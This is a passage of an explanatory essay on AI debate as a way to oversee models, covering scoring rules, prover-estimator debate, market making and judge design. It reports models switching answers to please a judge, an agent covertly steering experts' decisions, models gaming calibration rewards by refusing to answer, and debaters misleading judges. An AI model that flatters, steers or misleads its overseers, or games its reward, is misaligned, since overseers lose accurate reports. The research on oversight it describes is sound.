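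The comparison between foxes and hedgehogs has weaknesses too. The labels rely on experts' self-descriptions, and Tetlock could observe thinking styles but not assign them, so another trait might explain the foxes' better record. Simple algorithms also outperformed the experts. The comparison with random guessing depends on how hard the questions were, so it doesn't show that experts know nothing useful.

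Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched a large one after a National Academy of Sciences report stressed the need to track the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes what distinguished the tournament's best forecasters. They tended to be open-minded and to update their forecasts often, as foxes do, but they also scored higher on reasoning tests and knew more about politics. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information also helped. Unlike debaters, who have a reason to make each other look wrong, members of these teams had a reason to make each other more accurate.

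### When models forecast together

Forecasting questions would make a good test of hedging in AI debate. The outcome is unknown during the debate, but researchers can later score the judge's probability against it.

Language models were already fairly good forecasters by 2024. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment from that year in which twelve models together were about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. The paper also splits the Brier score into parts that correspond roughly to Tetlock's calibration and discrimination. Researchers could use that split to see whether a debate had made a judge's probabilities better calibrated, more informative or both.

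*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tests a method called debate on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from the FutureX benchmark. The method's average Brier scores were 0.182 on one set and 0.243 on the other. The second score is barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

However, in this kind of debate, several models forecast the same event, read each other's answers and revise their own. There are no advocates and no judge, and no model gains by refusing to change its forecast. The models also start from the same evidence, which limits what they can learn from each other. The paper is mainly about what happens when they start with different evidence.

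These scores therefore can't show how a judge would treat a debater who honestly gave an event a 70% chance. Testing this would require one debater to argue that the event will happen and the other that it won't, with the researchers varying how much doubt each admits.

### Moral questions and a debater's own view

Before their experiment with human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues tried debate on questions without an answer key (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025). Rahman and colleagues had argued that test questions should have verifiable answers. Carro and colleagues reply that debate training should also work on questions that don't, because poor verdicts there could reinforce bias and sycophancy. They add that a debater assigned a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer, so researchers need to know what debaters believe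 to test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The questions included moral dilemmas and contentious topics, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models answered every question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief and kept only the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models stayed consistent. This makes the beliefs more credible, but it also removes many of the questions on which a model had reason to hedge.

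In some of the debates and consultancies, a model chose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description to suggest that the judge would disagree with the model. If the model put duty above retribution, for instance, it read about a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that the description suggested the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without a description.

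Facing an opponent didn't reliably stop the models from switching answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. In an open protocol, a model may therefore choose its answer to please the judge before tone becomes relevant.

The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character in the description. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

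But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, in which case a debater defending its own view would usually have been defending the judge's view as well. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with average agreement of 78% in consultancy and about 85% in debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's opinions mattered a great deal, but they didn't measure them beforehand.

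When debaters took turns, speaking second helped too. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous turns, but their questions had right answers. Speaking last may help more when the judge has no fact to check.

GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's own view, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

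Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they don't know whether the analogy applies to AI. Another possibility is that the less intuitive side of a moral question needs more support. Either way, the more combative arguments were less persuasive, which is slight evidence against the idea that aggression wins debates. The judge's own opinions could also explain this result, and the researchers didn't measure how confident the arguments sounded.

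People may argue about equally well for and against what they believe. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders succeeded 50% of the time when they argued for their own initial answer and 48% when they argued against it. The experiment used questions with right answers, so its result may differ from Carro and colleagues' because of the questions rather than the speakers.

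### Judgement calls

People usually assume that experts who give work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Each estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

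The analysis involved four choices between defensible options, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms in the programme |
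| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |

A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants, who didn't know about the coin toss, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to the German article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026).

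The agent had this influence without lying. It argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 77% of the decisions, it stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an opponent would have had no falsehood to refute. But the coin tosses still shaped the conclusions. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a fairly small direct effect of 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin tosses alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

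When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest. Developers who read judges' explanations to find out why a debater won could similarly miss the debater's influence on the judges.

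The agent did improve the work in other respects. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who ignored the agent to avoid its influence might therefore do worse overall.

The 86% figure may not apply to everyday use. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used a single task with invented data, and chose participants who knew the methods but not the subject. Just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The agent also helped carry out the analysis, so some participants may have accepted its preferences to save effort. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

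Even without instructions to favour anything, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts might therefore agree with each other only because they all used this agent.

The trial had no hedged agent and no opposing one, so it can't show how much either would have reduced the agent's influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Debate would supply both arguments. But if the judge must name a winner even when both options are defensible, training would reward the debater who made a small difference between them seem decisive.

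## Paying debaters for accurate probabilities

The arguments for and against debate have so far mostly assumed that a debater earns more reward when the judge prefers its answer. On a third view, this rule is what favors boldness, and a different rule could favor honest doubt even with two systems still arguing against each other.

In Heckett's *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), each debater wants only to win and adapts to whatever rule the decision-maker announces, so the decision-maker must find a good rule. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) similarly grades protocols by how much more they reward a truthful agent than a lying one. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the truthful agent's advantage is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. But this measure only compares truth with falsehood,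 so it can't show whether a truthful agent gets a higher reward by admitting its doubts.

The way answers are rewarded affects whether people admit they don't know. Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Everyone should then guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold the examiner picks. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 70% sure would then lose 0.2 points on average by answering (0.7 − 0.3 × 3), so they should say "I don't know".

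Debate researchers have tried milder changes, such as allowing draws, which had little effect in Kenton and colleagues' work, or letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues do. Scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities goes further, because it rewards them for stating exactly how much doubt they have.

### Why the Brier score favours honesty

Suppose a debater believes that answer A has a probability *p* of being right, and reports the probability *q*. Under the Brier score, it pays (1 − *q*)² if A is right and *q*² if A is wrong. Its expected cost is

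*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The debater can't reduce *p*(1 − *p*) by changing its report, since that term comes from its real uncertainty. It can reduce only (*q* − *p*)², the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* = *p*.

Reporting 95% instead of 70% adds 0.25², or 0.0625, which is why the calibrated speech about the speed limit averaged 0.21 and the bold one 0.2725. Reporting 45% adds the same amount, so a debater does no better by being evasive than by being bold.

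Statisticians call a payment with this property a proper scoring rule. Some payments that look just as sensible don't have it. If the penalty were the plain gap between the debater's report and the outcome, instead of the squared gap, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*. That is 0.42 for an honest report of 70% but only 0.30 for a claim of complete certainty.

A Brier payment could also help a debater that has to argue for B. The debater could make the best case for B in its speech and still report a 30% chance that B is right.

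### When the verdict stands in for the truth

All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns whether A was right. Debate is meant for questions where the judge can't easily find that out, so designers may be tempted to score A against the judge's verdict instead.

Suppose the judge favours A 70% of the time when the debater reports 70%, but 90% of the time when the debater reports 95%. Reporting 95% then gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.9025 = 0.0925, less than half the average penalty for honestly reporting 70%.

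| What settles the score | Cost of reporting 70% | Cost of reporting 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| A verdict that the report can sway | 0.21 | 0.0925 |

Even a less gullible judge can reward overconfidence. If *v* is the chance of a favourable verdict, reporting 95% carries an expected penalty of 0.9025 − 0.9*v*, which falls below 0.21 once *v* passes about 77%. A shift of 7 percentage points in the verdicts is enough to make 95% the better report. Rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, although the experiment didn't vary stated confidence.

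Hiding the debater's probability from the judge would keep it from swaying the verdict, but the speech still could. The debater would also have reason to report its chance of winning, which may be far from its chance of being right.

Theorists call this problem performative prediction, where a forecast changes the event it is about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts do not affect outcomes, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

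In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) looked for payments that encourage honest forecasts even when a forecast can influence the outcome. They wanted the forecast to still match the forecaster's beliefs after it has had its effect. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has only limited influence, they found payments that bring the forecaster's best report as close to this target as one likes. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

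Even perfectly accurate forecasts would not be enough for debate. If reporting 90% leads to a favourable verdict 90% of the time, the forecast is accurate, but it predicts the verdict of a judge whom the debater has misled.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. In a simple version, each debater's reward is its score minus its opponent's, so neither gains by making the verdict easier for both to predict. In the example, this reduces the gain from bold reporting but doesn't eliminate it. If the opponent honestly gives A 70% while the bold report raises the chance of a verdict for A to 90%, the opponent's penalty is 0.13. The bold debater still gains 0.0375, down from 0.1175 without the competition.

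### What else could settle the score

The score must depend on something the debater can't influence by arguing. For forecasts, this can be the outcome. If the debate is about whether road deaths will fall again next year, developers can wait a year and score the debaters' probabilities against what happened. That would make training slow, and it wouldn't work for a question like what caused last year's fall, because no later event will reveal the answer.

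Developers could also have experts thoroughly investigate a random sample of debates and pay the debaters according to what the experts find. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, includes audits in a model of forecasters who can influence outcomes. Proper scoring rules alone don't deter manipulation in Chan's model, but a simple class of other rules does.

Whether honesty is the debater's best strategy depends on how developers combine audits with verdicts. Suppose in the example that experts audit a share *s* of the debates and verdicts settle the rest. The bold report's average penalty is 0.0925 + 0.18*s* and the honest one's is still 0.21, so the honest report does better only if the experts audit at least about two thirds of all debates. If developers instead score stated confidence only in audited debates, honesty is best however small the share, as long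 as the debater can't tell which debates the experts will check. The drawback is that the debater then learns nothing about calibration from most debates. The experts must also be better than the judge at resisting the debater's arguments, or they will repeat the judge's mistakes.

Another option is to base the reward on small claims within the argument. A judge who can't say what caused the fall in road deaths may still be able to check how far traffic fell on a particular street. But a debater could be well calibrated about traffic counts and overconfident about what they imply together, so the reward has to take into account how the small claims bear on the large one.

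### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol for tangled arguments that makes this connection. One system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states probabilities and never has to defend a rival answer. A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
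2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and offers a few subclaims that would together settle the question.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed procedure works out what that implies for the larger claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named. It loses if the result differs in the other direction.
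5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gains or loses the gap between this judgment and the estimator's probability, again depending on whether it named the right direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives the lower speed limit a 40% chance of being the main cause, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, the prover gains 0.30 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round. If the prover had said "too high", it would have lost the same amount on average. If the estimator's probabilities are consistent, the prover gains nothing on average, whichever it says.

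This has an effect on the estimator similar to that of a Brier score, since the estimator loses whenever its probability is wrong in a direction that the prover can predict. The prover only names a direction, so the protocol doesn't train it to state its own confidence.

The estimator can also win by admitting what it doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says no range contains a factor. In older protocols, the opponent has to choose a range to attack, and will usually choose the wrong one.

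Suppose there are 20 such ranges and exactly one contains a factor. An estimator can give the claim about each range a 5% chance of being false, while also saying that one of the 20 claims must be false. If the prover picks a range with no factors, the estimator's probability is off by only 5 percentage points, so the prover gains very little. An ordinary critic in the same position would have to bluff or concede.

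### What the theorem requires

The main guarantee requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, so a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument.

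Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives *ρ* = 4. A ten-step argument that fails if any one step is wrong has *ρ* = 10. The protocol therefore favours conclusions that rest on many partly independent pieces of evidence, the kind a fox would offer, over those that rest on a long chain of reasoning.

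Some correct arguments lose as a result. An estimator can defeat a delicate argument by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if both systems have correctly identified the conclusion as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones. A dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument delicate, so these losses make the protocol less useful but not less safe.

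If the conditions hold on nearly every question, and the estimator responds nearly as well as possible to whatever strategy the prover uses, the prover's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5*ε*, where *ε* is a tolerance for error. Each condition may fail on at most a share *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. This is demanding, since with *ρ* = 4, three levels and a target of 90% accuracy, *ε* is 2% and each condition may fail on at most one question in 12,800.

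The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. The prover should therefore offer only a few subclaims at a time, far fewer than the 20 in the illustration above.

The theorem also assumes that the final human judgment is correct, so the protocol makes the judge's task smaller but still depends on the judge being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they haven't solved. They prove that a good enough estimator of manageable size exists, but their procedure for constructing it requires knowing the truth, so nobody could run it. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

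An earlier version of the theorem had an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof.

### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. Both were initially copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final claims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to lower its Brier score on claims that these models had labelled, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

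Neither the estimator nor the prover learned its role. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, and the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

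Guan and Hou conclude that a payment may favour honesty in theory but give a model a signal too weak or noisy to learn from. They call the failure structural, but they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes, and say it doesn't refute the protocol. They updated the prover only once every five training rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run. The prover also didn't learn to bluff successfully. The experiment is therefore evidence that models are hard to train with this protocol, not that its payments reward boldness.

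The training also departed from the theory. In the theoretical protocol, the estimator learns mostly from its losses to the prover. Here it was trained with a Brier score based on labels from stronger models, which teaches calibration more directly. The estimator struggled even with this help, which is a bad sign, although 1 billion parameters is very few for a task that involves passages of several thousand words.

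### Market making

Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), also separates arguing from estimating. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a human will eventually answer yes to a question. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing. After training, developers keep the predictor to answer questions and discard the adversary.

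The name comes from an analogy with betting markets. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the human says yes. A trader with an argument that would raise the human's probability of saying yes to 80% can buy the share and expect to gain 20 cents. If the trader also has an argument that would lower the probability to 30%, they can do better by betting on no, with an expected gain of 30 cents. Once no trader can profit from another argument, the price reflects what the human would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

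The adversary can argue boldly for one side, but the predictor gains nothing by sounding sure. If the human would end up 70% confident that the lower speed limit saved lives, the predictor does best by saying 70%. This resembles the earlier idea of training a separate assistant to state the judge's final probability after a debate.

It also has the same weakness as paying debaters by verdict. The predictor forecasts what the human will believe, so if a confident falsehood would persuade the human and no later argument would change their mind, an accurate forecast will match the false belief. Hubinger acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, but hopes that letting the adversary cross-examine earlier versions of itself would expose lies.

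The adversary must also optimize only its next argument, because one that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and earn a reward for each. And the process may never settle, since for some questions there may always be another argument that would change the human's mind.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on a range of models and five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued against it. The exchange ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

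Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points for Qwen models compared with the model's first answer. For OpenAI's models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. Two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each got worse on four of the five sets. Llama models gained 5 points on one set and about 1 point or less on the others.

These results provide little evidence about honesty. Gho and colleagues only prompted the models, so no model learned from a reward, and they assumed that both copies would argue in good faith. The predictor also revised its own opinion instead of forecasting a human's. Some of the improvement may have come simply from having more chances to think. Gho and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, which market making is supposed to reward.

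### How sure debaters are in private

Paying debaters for accurate probabilities works best if they have accurate probabilities to report. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether models do, using 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models. After each speech, the models privately stated how likely they were to win.

Since one side wins and the other loses, the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100%. But models gave themselves an average chance of 72.9% after their opening speeches and 83.3% after their last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher. If both debaters say 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would each get by saying 50%.

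The timing may explain some of the increase, because each model had just written its own speech and hadn't yet received the opponent's speech from the same round. It therefore always had one more speech for its own side than for the other. This can't justify the high opening figures, because a model's estimate should allow for the speech its opponent has also prepared.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves.

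| What the models knew | After opening speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The opponent was equally capable, and would see their stated chances | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Their chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The models were about as overconfident in private as in public, so they don't seem to have been exaggerating to intimidate the opponent. Telling them the odds made them much less overconfident, but their confidence still rose gradually as they argued.

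These figures measure the models' confidence that they would win, and a model could be overconfident about winning while being realistic about whether its answer is right. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and their training hadn't rewarded them for accurate bets. The experiment therefore shows the habits that training with such a reward would have to change, but not how models would respond to it.

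Experiments suggest that arguing also does little to improve calibration when agents discuss a question with a known answer. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first round, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Agents who were 60% to 70% confident were right 63% of the time, while those at least 90% confident were right about 58% of the time.

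*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that when two models disagreed, their raw confidence scores often failed to show which was right. Correcting the scores with a standard statistical method raised one pair's final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. A judge who trusted the raw scores could therefore easily side with the wrong model.

### Training models to state their confidence

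Models can learn to give more accurate probabilities if training rewards them for it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give an answer and the probability that it was right. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated probability.

The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. If it gives an answer it is 70% sure of, its expected penalty is at least 0.21. With the combined reward, a model that honestly reports the probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. That is 0.49 for an answer it is 70% sure of and 0 for a deliberate mistake, so the model does best by giving its best answer.

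Tan and colleagues showed that models really do learn to cheat when the balance is wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards, and this was its accuracy on questions from which they had removed none, some or all of the relevant passages:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
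| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier score counts double, an honest model's average reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when the model is less than 50% sure of its answer. It therefore scores better by giving up on hard questions. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, much like the evasive speaker in the speed-limit example. Penalizing overconfidence too heavily can therefore produce a model that avoids committing to an answer.

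With the balanced reward, Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. On questions like those in training, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the balanced reward, while accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. In mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

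The new reward reduced the gap much more than instructions did. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had a gap of 0.09 even without that reasoning. This fits the third view. It also fits the way Kenton and colleagues' critics came to ignore instructions to put truth before winning.

Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. The gap there was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training, and the model could still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted each other. This is a concern for debate because developers would want to use it on subjects with no answer key to train on. Newer methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) keep the same combined reward and add the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

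*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models to state calibrated confidence in discussions and to take account of each other's confidence. The models pool their answers instead of competing for a verdict, so they have less reason to exaggerate.

All of this training requires developers to know which answers are right. If they used the same combined reward in a debate but counted an answer as right whenever the verdict favoured the debater, the debater would earn *v*² − (*q* − *v*)² on average, where *v* is again its chance of a favourable verdict. It would do best by making *v* as high as it could and then reporting *v* accurately, so it would become well calibrated about its own persuasiveness. In the speed-limit example, the honest report would earn 0.49 and the bold one about 0.81.

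Developers could instead teach calibration on questions with known answers before any debate begins. Guan and Hou suggest doing this with the estimator, which would train alone until its probabilities were accurate and only then face a prover that is learning to beat it. It is still untested whether the probabilities would stay accurate once training rewards winning.

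## Changing the roles, the judges and the format

Scoring a debater's probabilities requires known answers for at least part of the training, but developers most want to use debate on questions without known answers. Other designs instead change what the critic may say, how the judge decides or what the judge reads.

### Letting the critic agree

A critic that wins only when the judge rejects a solution has a reason to object even to solutions it believes are right. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and the two can both win or both lose. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether it agrees before either makes a speech. They then argue for their own conclusions over two rounds, without switching sides, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right.

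The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic comments on it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge could see each problem in full, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden evidence.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can make a judge that accepts everything look better than it is. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving the verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60% of solutions are right and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

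The last two columns below cover only verdicts that were right. They show how often the judge had checked something for itself.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
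| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. In those pairings, debate helped mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception: it was too strict when it was given only the solution, and the critic mainly helped it accept correct ones.

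In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

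*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's online account, gives an example of each outcome. One programming problem was to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program would accept three points and a total of three, but the critic pointed out that three points give a total of at least five. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program, which it had accepted without a critic.

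In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge worked through that input in writing, but relied on a special case the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Neither outcome obviously depended on how sure the critic sounded, although the researchers didn't measure tone. The tree objection worked because it included a small calculation the judge could do.

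It is hard to know from only five pairings how general the two conditions are. Both failed in the same two pairings, so either one might matter more, or both might simply reflect how capable the judge is. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the larger debater model shrank debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge needed less help.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Removing all the later speeches made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings, and the verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap in the programming tests. The shortest useful format is therefore an answer, one independent critique and a verdict, at least when nobody is training the debaters.

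That condition matters a great deal for candour. These critics followed prompts and had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. When they erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and rarely invented objections. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 were also allowed to confirm right solutions, and they often did so until they learned in training that it wasn't rewarded. Critics that are allowed to agree probably won't keep doing so through training unless the reward supports it.

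### Is it still debate?

When the team presented the work online, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is more like an elaborate grader than an adversary. The researcher argued that work on supervising powerful systems has to test what happens when a debater tries to mislead the judge. The team accepted that their protocol wasn't adversarial and said they hoped to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

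The same researcher worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because debate makes judges' verdicts more evenly balanced. The team recalculated the results with a measure that gives random judges a score of zero, and the gains remained. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points in the three successful pairings.

They later suspected that much of the benefit came from judges simply following a better-informed critic, since the judges they examined did much worse when the critic was wrong. If so, a critic that learned to bluff could mislead many of those judges.

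The team also proposed a reward for training. When the two models disagree, the winner gets a reward and the loser gets a penalty. When they agree, both get a penalty if they are wrong and nothing if they are right.

The earlier example of the critic shows how this might work. The judge sided with the critic on 20% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones. Suppose every gain or loss is 1 point.

| Critic's belief that the solution is right | Expected reward for agreeing | Expected reward for objecting |
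|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| 60% | −0.40 | −0.12 |

The critic now endorses a solution it is 90% sure of, whereas the zero-sum reward discouraged it from doing so. With these numbers, it still objects whenever it is less than about 73% sure, even if it thinks the solution is probably right, because agreeing exposes it to the penalty for a shared mistake.

Applying that penalty also requires knowing when both models are wrong. If developers used the judge's verdict instead, the two models could avoid the penalty by agreeing on anything the judge would accept.

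### Panels, criteria and instructions

Developers could try to make the judge harder to sway instead of changing the debaters. The simplest way is to add more judges. If three judges are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right about 72% of the time. But if they share a weakness for confident speakers, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and voting will help much less.

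Voting helped the human panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment, especially when confident members' votes counted for more, but it didn't significantly help panels of models. The experiment didn't train debaters to win over the panel. A debater trained against a weighted vote would gain more by making one judge very sure than by mildly persuading two, so the weighting could reward the overconfidence that developers want to remove.

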